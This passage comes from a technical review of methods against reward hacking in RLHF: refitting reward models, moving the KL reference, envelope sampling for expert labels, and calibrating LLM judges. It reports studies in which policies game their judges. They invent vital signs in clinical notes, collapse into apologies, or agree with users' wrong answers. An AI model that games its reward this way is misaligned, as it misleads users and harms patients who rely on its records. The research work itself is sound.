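| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
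| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row of the table averages results from three random seeds, and the other rows use one seed each. The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt and needs no value function. In the summary runs, three stages of OCRM used as many training samples as PPO, so the gains there did not come from longer training. The gains were much smaller for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, three stages raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a longer run, a fourth stage added 2.7 points and a fifth added 0.5.

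The extra computation is modest. A refit took 52 minutes, including ten for the weights, and a full three-stage run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

### Refitting less often worked better

Ackermann and colleagues found that longer intervals between refits gave a higher final gold score and a higher score at the same KL. Refitting every 10,000 samples did significantly worse than refitting every 100,000. If covariate shift were the only problem, frequent refits should help, because they keep the reward model closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value function causes the difference. It starts from scratch after each refit and stays inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples, so with short intervals, much of the policy's training uses poor gradient estimates. A short interval could still be better for a developer who can run only a little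 PPO training.

That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) moved the KL reference at regular intervals while keeping the reward model frozen. They used a variant of GRPO, so there was no value function to reset, and longer intervals still generally gave better results. Something about moving the reference seems to make long stages work better, whether or not the reward model is refitted.

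### Is it the weights or the moved reference?

The weights in the language-model experiments were almost equal. The policies moved tens of nats from the base policy, so raw weights would have given a handful of pairs almost all the influence. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰, about 22,000, into 1.01. They also replaced the base policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% base policy and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10 and the final weight at 1.002. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90.

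The OCRM paper justifies its exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But with 106 tokens per answer, that would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer or 0.005 for a pair, which is five to nine times larger than the one used. The guarantee that the fit approaches θ_new applies only to the raw weights. Applying OCRM to a language model's reward model is very close to training it again on the same data.

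An ablation on summaries with Pythia 1B separates some of the steps:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Refitting the reward model added 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. These are single runs, and win rates in the main experiment had standard deviations of roughly two to three points across three seeds, so the gain from refitting could be due to chance.

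The appendix gives little evidence that the weights matter. In a test of two-stage OCRM, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03 the weights are far from equal, since a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps only 5% of its influence. If the weights mattered much, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should produce a trend, but the win rate shows none and varies by about as much as refitting added in the ablation. The test omits the necessary control, an exponent of zero, which would refit the reward model with equal weights.

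The best evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem. The policy chose points in a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the bumpy true reward. Refitting with raw weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. So reweighting works when the reward model is clearly misspecified and the ratios are manageable, but it isn't clear that either condition holds for a language model.

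The results with the frozen reward model strengthen the case for the moved reference. They come from the same summary task, with the same gold model and number of labelled pairs:

| Policy | PPO → three-stage OCRM (2025) | GRPO → GRPO with moved reference (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% → 73.6% | 62.2% → 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% → 75.4% | 68.5% → 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% → 89.6% | 82.5% → 82.0% |

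For both Pythia models, moving the reference alone did at least as well as OCRM. The 28-point gain for the 2.8B model looks less impressive beside the 2026 baseline, which had a carefully tuned KL penalty. Moving the reference did not help Qwen 2.5 1.5B, while OCRM improved it by nine points, so refitting may have helped there. But that comparison is between runs with different optimisers and includes only one OCRM run.

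### Why would moving the reference help?

In theory, training in several stages with the same reward model shouldn't achieve anything that a single stage with a weaker penalty couldn't. If every stage reaches its optimum, k stages with reward model r turn the base policy π into π · exp(kβr), up to a normalizing constant. A single stage with the penalty weight divided by k gives the same policy.

Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with a penalty weight of 0.3 and a moving reference to one with a constant weight of 0.06. By the point where theory predicts the same policy for both, their reward model scores were similar, but the run with the moving reference had a much higher gold score. Lowering the penalty in steps on the same schedule also helped, but less than moving the reference.

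Their explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. In a Pythia 1B run, the policy gradient grew at the start of each stage and shrank after the score levelled off. As it shrank, the peak became less sharp and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell. On this account, the frozen reward model becomes more accurate again because the policy moves to answers that the reward model scores correctly. Long stages help because much of this improvement happens after the score stops rising.

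Ackermann and colleagues also penalised the squared size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty. On chatbot instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, this gave Qwen 2.5 3B a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty and 49.2% for a moving reference. The moving reference did not clearly improve on the ordinary penalty at the two smaller model sizes either, so its success on summaries may not carry over to other tasks.

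The theory assumes a continuous space of answers and a true reward that changes smoothly across it. It also covers only sharp errors. A reward model that overrates all long or flattering answers has a broad peak, where a policy could settle with a small gradient and a poor true reward.

Refitting could help even with equal weights. After three stages of OCRM, the ideal policy is π · exp(β(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)), whereas moving the reference alone gives π · exp(3βr₁). Refitting in effect replaces one reward model with the average of three, which cancels some of their individual errors but not the errors they share. All three learn from the same labels, so the closest comparison is an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such an ensemble gained two points over single models under best-of-64. Refitting added a similar amount in the ablation, but nobody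 has tested whether the cause is the same.

For a developer with no label budget, moving the reference is the easier method to try first, because it needs neither a refit nor the base policy's probabilities. But it depends on each stage ending with a sound policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, an overoptimised policy's errors persisted when training continued from it, while ordinary PPO on the summary task mostly stagnated, which left a policy worth continuing from.

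### Learning from unlabelled answers

The current policy can supply the answers that the old set lacks, but without new labels a method needs another way to judge which are better. One early attempt, RLP-SPG, samples ten answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method labels an answer from it as preferred and an answer from another group as rejected. Ackermann and colleagues found that refitting on these synthetic labels did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons.

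MetaRM uses the spread of the reward model's own scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that after PPO training a reward model gave nearly the same score to different answers to a prompt. They sample five answers per prompt from the latest policy and measure the spread as

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|),

where k is the number of answers and the sum runs over all pairs. Each training step first shifts the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises J. It then computes the ordinary preference loss on old labelled pairs at the shifted parameters, and applies the resulting gradient to the original ones. To a first approximation, this minimises

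L + η · (∇L · ∇J),

where L is the preference loss and η the size of the shift. The second term is lowest when a step that fits the old labels better also spreads out the new scores.

Dou and colleagues ran several rounds with Llama 2 7B, adapting the reward model to the latest policy before each one. GPT-4 compared the results with the supervised model's answers on 100 prompts per task, and MetaRM's policy won this often (the rest were ties or losses):

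| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | – | – | 72% |

Each task improved for three or four rounds and then got worse. A drop of five points on 100 prompts could easily be chance, but it happened on all three tasks, and human judges saw it too. MetaRM's best rounds beat ordinary PPO, for example by 65% to 5% on helpfulness. However, the best round was chosen after the fact, and no control ran for the same number of rounds with an unchanged reward model, so extra training may explain part of the advantage.

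*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step and gives it the policy's hidden states as an additional input. These are the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing an answer. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation, and the hidden states' influence grows during training. After each policy update, R2M labels the highest-scoring answer to each prompt "preferred" and the lowest-scoring "rejected". It then trains only the attention module and the scoring layer, using the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs plus a term that rewards uneven scores within a group.

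With Llama 3 8B and RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states appear to matter. Replacing them with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%, and training only the scoring layer on self-generated labels lowered the summary win rate to 66.9%, well below RLOO with a frozen reward model.

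Huang and colleagues also report that in the Llama run, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4. This is a surprisingly large gain without new labels, but the answers being compared came from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't establish that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new answers. Their theorem doesn't establish this either, because although it gives R2M a smaller upper bound on error than an ordinary reward model, the part of the bound due to changes in the policy is the same for both.

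Both methods tend to reinforce whatever ranking the reward model already has. J depends only on the size of the gap between two scores, so it is equally high whether the honest or the flattering answer scores higher, and its gradient widens the gap in its current direction. R2M's labels agree with the current ranking by construction. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores, and a policy that collapsed into apologising. With that reward model, R2M would label the apologetic answer as preferred. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores cancel out on average, but a consistent bias toward apologies would not.

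Some of the benefit may come from stronger optimisation. Doubling every score has the same effect on the exponential tilt as doubling β, and R2M's policies moved further from the base policy than those trained with plain RLOO. When the R2M researchers kept only the term that rewards uneven scores, about half of the improvement on AlpacaEval remained. A control with a weaker KL penalty would show how much of the improvement a developer could get without changing the reward model.

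Spreading out the scores is most likely to help when the reward model still ranks the new answers correctly but scores them too close together. Checking the ranking takes some labelled pairs of answers from the current policy. About 85 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 65% from random guessing at the 5% significance level.

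## Choosing which outputs to label before optimisation

A developer can also collect expert labels before the main training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple version in which experts label n outputs, the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, and the base policy then trains once on the corrected scores. The developer must choose which distribution to draw the n outputs from.

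The outputs to label are usually sampled from the base policy, but training shifts the policy toward outputs the judge scores highly. Suppose the judge's scores for base-policy answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 5. Under the exponential tilt, the top-scoring tenth of those answers makes up 40% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half makes up only 8%. A random sample of base-policy answers puts half the labels on that bottom half. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among the best answers. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

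### Error times coverage

Write h for the true reward, r for the corrected judge's score and ρ for the distribution that supplied the labelled outputs. The regret is how much worse the policy trained on r does than one trained on h, measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures the error that remains on outputs from ρ after the correction. It is a variance because adding a constant to every score does not change the exponential tilt. C is the coverage factor, the largest density ratio between ρ and any policy on the path from the policy trained on r to the policy trained on h.

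The proof moves the scores from r to h using r_t = r + t(h − r) for t between 0 and 1. The regret is exactly β times the integral of (1 − t) · Var_t(h − r), where Var_t is the variance under the policy trained on r_t. Each of these variances is at most C times the variance under ρ, and the integral of (1 − t) is one half.

In the first section's example of rare bad answers, the variance of the judge's error on base-policy answers is only 0.04. But at β = 5, bad answers are 60 times as common after training, so the bound is about 5.9, while the actual regret is about 1.0. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a similar bound, in which a coefficient based on the chi-squared divergence multiplies the reward model's error on its training data.

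### The envelope

The coverage factor depends on h, which is unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume a set of plausible score functions that contains both h and r. Training on each function f in the set would ideally give a policy π_f. The envelope takes, for each output x, the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, and rescales the results to add up to one:

ρ*(x) = max_f π_f(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the maxima over all outputs.

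Suppose only two policies are plausible. The first gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The maxima are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum Z is 1.7 and the envelope is 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Neither policy has a density ratio above 1.7 relative to the envelope. If the labelled outputs came from the first policy instead, answer C would have a ratio of 8 under the second.

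No distribution has a smaller worst-case factor than the envelope. For any ρ, the worst-case factor is the largest value of max_f π_f(x) / ρ(x) over outputs x. This is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which is Z. For the envelope, the ratio equals Z at every output, so its worst-case factor is exactly Z. Yuri Shtarkov published this result in 1987, in work on coding theory.

The envelope minimises the coverage factor, but the variance in the bound also depends on ρ. Dandapanthula and colleagues replace this variance with its largest possible value over all ρ, so another distribution could still give lower regret in a particular case.

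#### The closed form

To calculate the envelope, Dandapanthula and colleagues start from π_j, the policy that results from training on the uncorrected judge's score j. The plausible scores are those that differ from j by an amount u with two limits: its standard deviation over π_j's outputs is at most M, and its values on any two outputs differ by at most S. If π_j gives output x with probability s, the highest plausible probability of x is

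s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of M / √(s(1 − s)) and S.

The score that favours x most raises x alone by σ, which multiplies the odds of x by exp(βσ). With βσ = 5, this roughly doubles the probability of an answer that starts at 50%, taking it to 99%, but multiplies the probability of an answer that starts at 0.1% by 129, taking it to 13%. The envelope is therefore π_j with extra weight on its rare outputs.

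There are two ways to sample from it:

- **Rejection:** draw an output from π_j and keep it with probability exp(−βS) times the factor by which its probability could rise. This needs no further training, but it can be very slow. In one simulation with five possible outputs, it would have taken about 240,000 draws per accepted sample.
- **Fine-tuning:** add a bonus to the judge's score, equal to the logarithm of that factor divided by β, and train on the sum. The ideal result is exactly the envelope. In small simulated problems, natural-gradient training recovered the envelope in all 1,458 runs, while the Adam optimiser with sampled gradients did so in 1,026. Dandapanthula and colleagues have not shown that this works for a language model.

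Both methods require a training run on the faulty judge before experts label anything.

### A hundred rare mistakes

The case for the envelope is clearest in a simplified model of that example. The model has one good answer and K equally likely kinds of bad answer, whose total probability under the base policy is ε. Labelling an answer corrects the judge's score only for answers of the same kind.

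Let δ be the tolerated chance of failure. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labels from the base policy still fail, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any n up to

(K / 2ε) · ln(K / (8 ln(1/δ))),

while labels from the envelope succeed with the same probability once n reaches

2(K + 1) · ln(K/δ).

With K = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 1,536 envelope labels are enough, but 7,142 base-policy labels are not. Labelling fails if at least 12 bad kinds remain uncorrected. If the judge scores bad outputs +1 and β = 5, those 12 kinds would make up 15% of the trained policy's output. Typically, about 49 kinds remain uncorrected after 7,142 base-policy labels, and they make up 42% of the output. If every kind is corrected, bad outputs make up 0.007%.

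The theorem's bound for the base policy requires at least 8 ln(1/δ) bad kinds, which is 24 here. Its guarantee for the envelope has two conditions. Optimisation pressure must be high enough that bad outputs make up at least half of what π_j produces, which means β ≥ 4.6 in this example, and β times the smaller of 2M and S must be at least ln(2K), which is 5.3. With M = 1 and S = 2, which are just large enough for the plausible set to contain the true reward, β = 5 meets both conditions.

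The two numbers understate the envelope's advantage, because one is a point at which base-policy labels are still failing and the other is a cautious estimate of when envelope labels are sure to have succeeded. The problem is like collecting a full set of cards from random packets, where progress depends on how often each card turns up. The base policy produces a given bad kind once in 10,000 outputs, and the envelope produces it about once in 100. Calculating the requirement directly for this example gives:

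| Source of labelled outputs | Chance of a given bad kind | Worst-case coverage factor | Labels for a 95% chance of finding all 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.01% | 9,900 | 76,000 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 0.60% | 165 | 1,260 |
| Envelope | 0.99% | 100 | 770 |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling after training instead of before it. The envelope's reweighting reduces the number of labels by only about a further 40%.

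The theorem also shows that no distribution can reliably succeed with 71 labels or fewer, so the envelope is within a constant factor of the best possible. But the model assumes that nothing learned about one mistake carries over to another. If one bad example were enough to correct every mistake, far fewer labels would be needed, though the base policy would still be by far the worst source. A 95% chance of finding a bad example would take 299 labels from the base policy, four from π_j and one from the envelope.

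Assuming a single good output is a more problematic simplification. The envelope gives extra weight to every rare output, whether or not the judge is wrong about it, so some labels go to harmless rare outputs. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, removing 90% of the regret took 16 labels with one good output and 64 with thirteen. This matters for language models because they have a vast number of good answers, each of them rare.

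### Invented vital signs

The main experiment used eight expert labels. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B scored them for completeness on nine elements. One element was whether the note documented vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, and scoring this rewarded invented readings. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and a pulse of 72, and Qwen3-8B gave it full marks.

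GPT-5.6 Terra took the expert's place and labelled one note from each of eight conversations, rating its quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented values. The notes were drawn either from the base policy or, by rejection sampling, from the envelope. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the judge's rubric. It saw the transcripts, the notes and both sets of scores, and had to justify every change by a disagreement in those examples. Finally, the base policy was trained by direct preference optimisation on the new rubric's rankings.

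These are the results on sixteen other conversations after 128 updates, averaged over three random seeds:

| Policy | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness, by the original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Rubric revised with base-policy labels | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Rubric revised with envelope labels | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

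The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. There was no difference after 32 updates, so a short trial run would have missed the problem. An earlier version of the experiment, with older Qwen models and Claude Opus 4.8 as expert and editor, showed the same pattern with a single seed. The rate of severe fabrication was 17.4% with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

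The envelope labels prevented harm, but training on the corrected judge raised the notes' quality by only 0.007 over the untrained policy, which is well within the noise.

The rubrics also suggest that the base-policy labels revealed unsupported claims in the notes, but not how much damage invented vital signs would do. All six revised rubrics, including the three based on base-policy notes, included an instruction to check claims against the transcript, but their penalties differed. Those based on envelope notes gave zero for vital signs if the note invented any numbers, while those based on base-policy notes only capped or reduced the score. In one of the base-policy rubrics, an unsupported claim generally limited the score to 1 out of 2, but a note without any vital signs got 0, so inventing them could still score higher than leaving them out.

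The expert was a language model, so it may have consistently missed some kinds of error itself. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes omissions as the main error in AI-written clinical notes, and found that language models detect them more reliably from a structured list of facts than by comparing note and transcript directly. GPT-5.6 Terra compared the note and transcript directly, and the policy trained with envelope labels wrote shorter notes, so some of that policy's measured advantage could come from omissions that the expert overlooked. The original judge's completeness scores are somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two trained policies was small and could be due to chance.

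### Agreeing with the user

The second experiment avoids the uncertainties of rubric editing and training. It corrects the judge by replacing its score with the true reward for each labelled answer, and it uses a formula to compute the trained policy exactly. Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer, and it can give only the correct answer or the user's. Its prompt includes a fact that supports the correct answer, so before training it is wrong only 3.1% of the time. The judge is the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Training on the uncorrected judge at β = 4 raises the error rate to 37.7%.

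There are 58 usable questions, so 116 answers to label.

| Source of labelled answers | Error after 64 draws | Error after 256 draws | Average draws to cover all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 37.4% | 33.5% | at least 14,200 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

The ratio between the base policy and the envelope is about 30, close to the theorem's predicted value of one divided by the base policy's error rate. This mainly checks the arithmetic, because the task has the same structure as the stylised model.

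Counting draws also exaggerates the saving in expert time, since nobody needs to label the same answer twice. With 58 different answers labelled, the error was 36.9% for the base policy and 19.4% for the envelope. Here a developer could label both answers to every question, which takes 116 labels, but labelling every possible answer isn't feasible when the policy writes free text.

### When the reweighting matters

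In both experiments, labelling the outputs of π_j directly worked nearly as well as using the envelope, or better. After 64 updates in the clinical task, 29 of 192 notes had severe fabrications with base-policy labels, four with envelope labels and one with labels from π_j. Notes from the π_j arm also had fewer unsupported claims than those from the envelope arm.

The two sources were almost the same in that task, sharing 17 of 24 labelled notes, and the formula shows why. The judge's and expert's scores both lie between 0 and 1, so S never needs to exceed 2. With the experiment's β of 10, rejection would then keep nearly every note whose probability is well below e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A note of several hundred tokens is almost always less likely than that, so the envelope would be practically identical to π_j. The researchers instead searched values of S up to 256 until the sampler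 accepted about 80% of notes. In effect, this discards roughly the most probable fifth, probably mostly short and formulaic notes. Discarding about half gave slightly worse results.

Reweighting does matter when the judge overrates several kinds of output to different degrees. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by about 400 if it scores three points higher, so π_j almost always produced the output scored 8. Labels from π_j corrected only that error and left the regret above 3.4, compared with 4.0 without labels. With 64 envelope labels, the regret fell below 0.2. But the simulation used the true reward to set M and S, which a developer could not do.

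Reweighting can also help when the judge underrates typical outputs. Training then moves π_j away from them, so labelling outputs from π_j no longer reveals the mistake. Labelling outputs from the base policy would work well in that case, and the envelope restores some weight to the typical outputs.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The envelope's guarantee requires the true reward to lie within M and S of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say typically cannot be verified. They suggest setting M to the root-mean-square difference between judge and expert on π_j's outputs, which takes expert labels on those outputs to estimate. If the true reward lies outside the set, the general regret bound still holds, but the coverage factor can exceed Z. A larger set is safer in theory but spreads the labels over more harmless outputs and increases the computation needed for sampling.

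The regret bound also assumes that training reaches the exponential tilt, but training can fall well short of it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in fewer than 60% of comparisons, far below what perfect optimisation would achieve. The paper attributes this to the direct preference optimisation objective, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. The clinical experiment used this method, with 32 comparisons between base-policy notes, so its results don't follow from the theorem, but they are evidence that labelling post-training outputs can help even when the theory doesn't strictly apply.

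A developer can estimate one part of the bound, Var_ρ(h − r), by holding some envelope labels out of the correction and measuring the corrected judge's error on them. Eight labels are too few to hold any out, but with a few hundred, this check would show whether a revised rubric had introduced new mistakes on the outputs that matter.

### One batch or several rounds?

Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that labelling π_j's outputs, correcting the judge and restarting from the base policy amounts to one round of iterated RLHF. The envelope also needs one preliminary training run, so it can save effort only if iterated RLHF would need more than one round.

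It could do so when the judge has several separate flaws of unequal size, as in the simulation with four bad outputs. An iterated loop would probably correct the score of 8 first, after which the next policy would move to the output scored 5, and the loop would need about four rounds in all. An envelope batch can expose all four flaws at once. For this to work on a language model, the flaws must exist before the correction, and π_j must produce outputs that reveal each flaw often enough for a sample to contain them. If there is only one major flaw, as with the vital signs, a single round with labels from π_j is simpler and seems to work just as well.

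One batch is unlikely to be enough if the next policy learns new ways to exploit the corrected judge, as happened in the work on evolving penalties. An early batch also cannot cover prompts that users have not yet sent. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated use of the envelope to future work and do not compare the envelope with several rounds of labelling on the same label budget.

Other methods choose labels without a preliminary run on the faulty judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects pairs of answers using a reward model's upper and lower estimates of their reward. This directs labels to answers the model is unsure about, so it would miss a judge that confidently gives full marks to invented vital signs. Zhang and colleagues take rare, excellent answers from stronger models and refine a rubric until it distinguishes between them. On medical questions, this raised a trained policy's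 win rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.7% to 34.4%, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Answers from stronger models show what the policy should aim for, but they may contain none of the exploits it would find during optimisation.

For developers who label in rounds, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how each pair is sampled. Some pairs come from the current policy as usual. In the others, one answer comes from a version of the policy pushed further in the direction training has taken it, and the other from a version pulled back towards the reference policy. In theory, a training step on these comparisons then points approximately in the direction that most improves the true objective. In iterated preference optimisation, with a reward model in place of human annotators, the method cut labelling and computing costs by over 40%. Pairs drawn from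 the two shifted versions are also more likely to contain one answer with a new habit and one without it.

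## Testing whether a judge's calibration still holds for a new policy

Developers often have to compare finished policies, such as the version in use, a larger model and a version with a new system prompt. If they calibrated a judge on the current version's answers, they need to know whether the calibration still holds for the others. Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation tests this by having each new policy answer the same prompts, scoring all the answers with the judge, and checking the calibration on a small sample of labeled answers from each policy.

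### From scores to labels

The first step is to label a random sample of the base policy's answers and fit a map from scores to labels. The basic version uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the labelled answers by score. When a label is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating until no decreases remain. For example, labels of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Averaging leaves the total unchanged, so the calibrated scores have the same mean as the labels, and the average error on the calibration set is zero.

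The recommended version also uses the length of the answer, because judges tend to favour long answers regardless of quality. The method first fits a smooth curve that predicts the label from score and length. It then ranks the answers by this prediction and applies isotonic regression to the ranks. Two answers with a score of 0.8 can therefore get different values, and the longer one gets the lower value if long answers with that score received lower labels.

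### The mean residual

Let Y be an answer's label, S its score, L its length and f the fitted map. The new policy's true value is the average of Y over its answers, and the estimated value is the average of f(S, L). The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

true value − estimated value = average of (Y − f(S, L)) over the new policy's answers.

The right-hand side is the mean residual. The identity holds for any judge and any map. In the first section's flattery example, answers that scored 0.8 had an average true reward of 0.80 under the base policy and 0.62 under the target policy, so the mean residual at that score is −0.18.

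A residual can have two causes. Write m₀ for the average label that the base policy's answers earn at a given score and length, and m₁ for the same average under the new policy. Then

mean residual = average of (m₁ − m₀) + average of (m₀ − f),

with both averages over the new policy's answers. The first term is the change in what a score stands for. The second is the error in fitting the map, which can be large if the new policy's scores lie where the calibration set had few labels. Only the second term shrinks as the calibration set grows.

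Landesberg and Narayan turn the identity into a rule:

1. Label a random sample of the new policy's answers. They suggest 50 to 200.
2. Run a t-test of whether the mean residual is zero.
3. If the test finds no significant difference, keep the calibration.
4. If it does, refit the map with labels from this policy, rely on labels alone, or decline to report a level for the policy.

They also do not report a level if more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the range of the labelled scores and the calibration map is flat at the edges of that range, because the labels then give no information about how quality changes beyond it.

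A developer can still rank policies when their absolute scores are unreliable, provided the gaps between those scores are larger than the bias. Sood (2026) argues that absolute scores can drift between domains and judges, and so adapts the method to estimate how often one policy would beat another on a random prompt. The pairwise probabilities used in that estimate also need calibration.

After a failed test, a developer can also add the measured mean residual to the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan advise against this by default because it corrects only the mean. But a developer who wants only the mean could do it without any test, since the identity guarantees that the result is right on average. The correction also adds noise. With 50 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, its standard error is 0.042, so it makes the estimate worse on average unless the bias is larger than that.

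### Five policies on 4,961 prompts

The main benchmark uses 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano is the judge, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplies the labels. Both models score answers from 0 to 100 using the same instructions. The scores below are rescaled to 0–1.

| Policy | Model and instructions | Mean residual |
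|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B | Zero by construction |
| Clone | The same, with a different random seed | Around zero |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Around zero |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine varying its answers and pick the one that helps the user most | Around zero |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user | −0.31 |

Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies, so they set the significance threshold at 0.0125 for each. The unhelpful policy failed (p < 0.001). They describe the other three as centred at zero but give no exact figures.

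They also conclude that the unhelpful policy's rank was still right, because its "corrected value" of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75 or so. The label "corrected" must be a slip. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true value is about 0.17. If 0.31 had already been subtracted, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, and the judge would have ranked the unhelpful policy first.

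Calibration added only a few percentage points to the judge's accuracy at ranking policies, which was already good. Averaged over all sample sizes and numbers of labels, the judge's raw scores put two policies in the right order 90.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the basic calibration and 94.4% for the version that includes length. When every prompt was used and 5% of the base policy's answers were labeled (about 250), accuracy reached 99%.

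Calibration made much more difference to the levels. The typical error of an estimated value fell from 0.083 with raw scores to 0.022 with the basic calibration, or 0.026 with length included. The raw scores' standard error was only 0.004, so their 95% intervals were centred about twenty standard errors from the true value and never contained it in 50 repetitions. Calibrating the scores but treating the calibration map as exact gave intervals that contained the true value 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the map on 2,000 random resamples of the data and adding a correction for the average residual on the labelled answers gave about 95% coverage. The accompanying software now computes its default intervals from a formula instead of by resampling. In a corrected rerun reported in its documentation, *CJE*, these intervals had 93.9% coverage without length and 95.6% with it.

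These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, so they apply only to policies for which the judge's calibration still holds. Intervals of this kind cannot account for a bias that is absent from the calibration data.

The documentation also calls the benchmark "a model-reference study, not human validation". If GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 overrate the same answers, the residual will be small even though both are wrong. HealthBench provides some evidence with human labels, because physicians graded 29,511 pairs, each made up of a medical answer and a criterion. Compared with the physicians' majority verdicts, GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. With 5% of the physicians' labels, the calibrated estimates came within about two points of the physicians' overall figure. But this test used a single split of one pool of answers, so it didn't show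 whether calibration holds when the policy changes.

A more serious gap is that none of the five policies was optimised against the judge. Three were ordinary assistants, and the unhelpful one was not designed to score well. A policy trained on GPT-4.1 nano's scores would be a harder and more relevant test.

### A judge that cannot tell good code from bad

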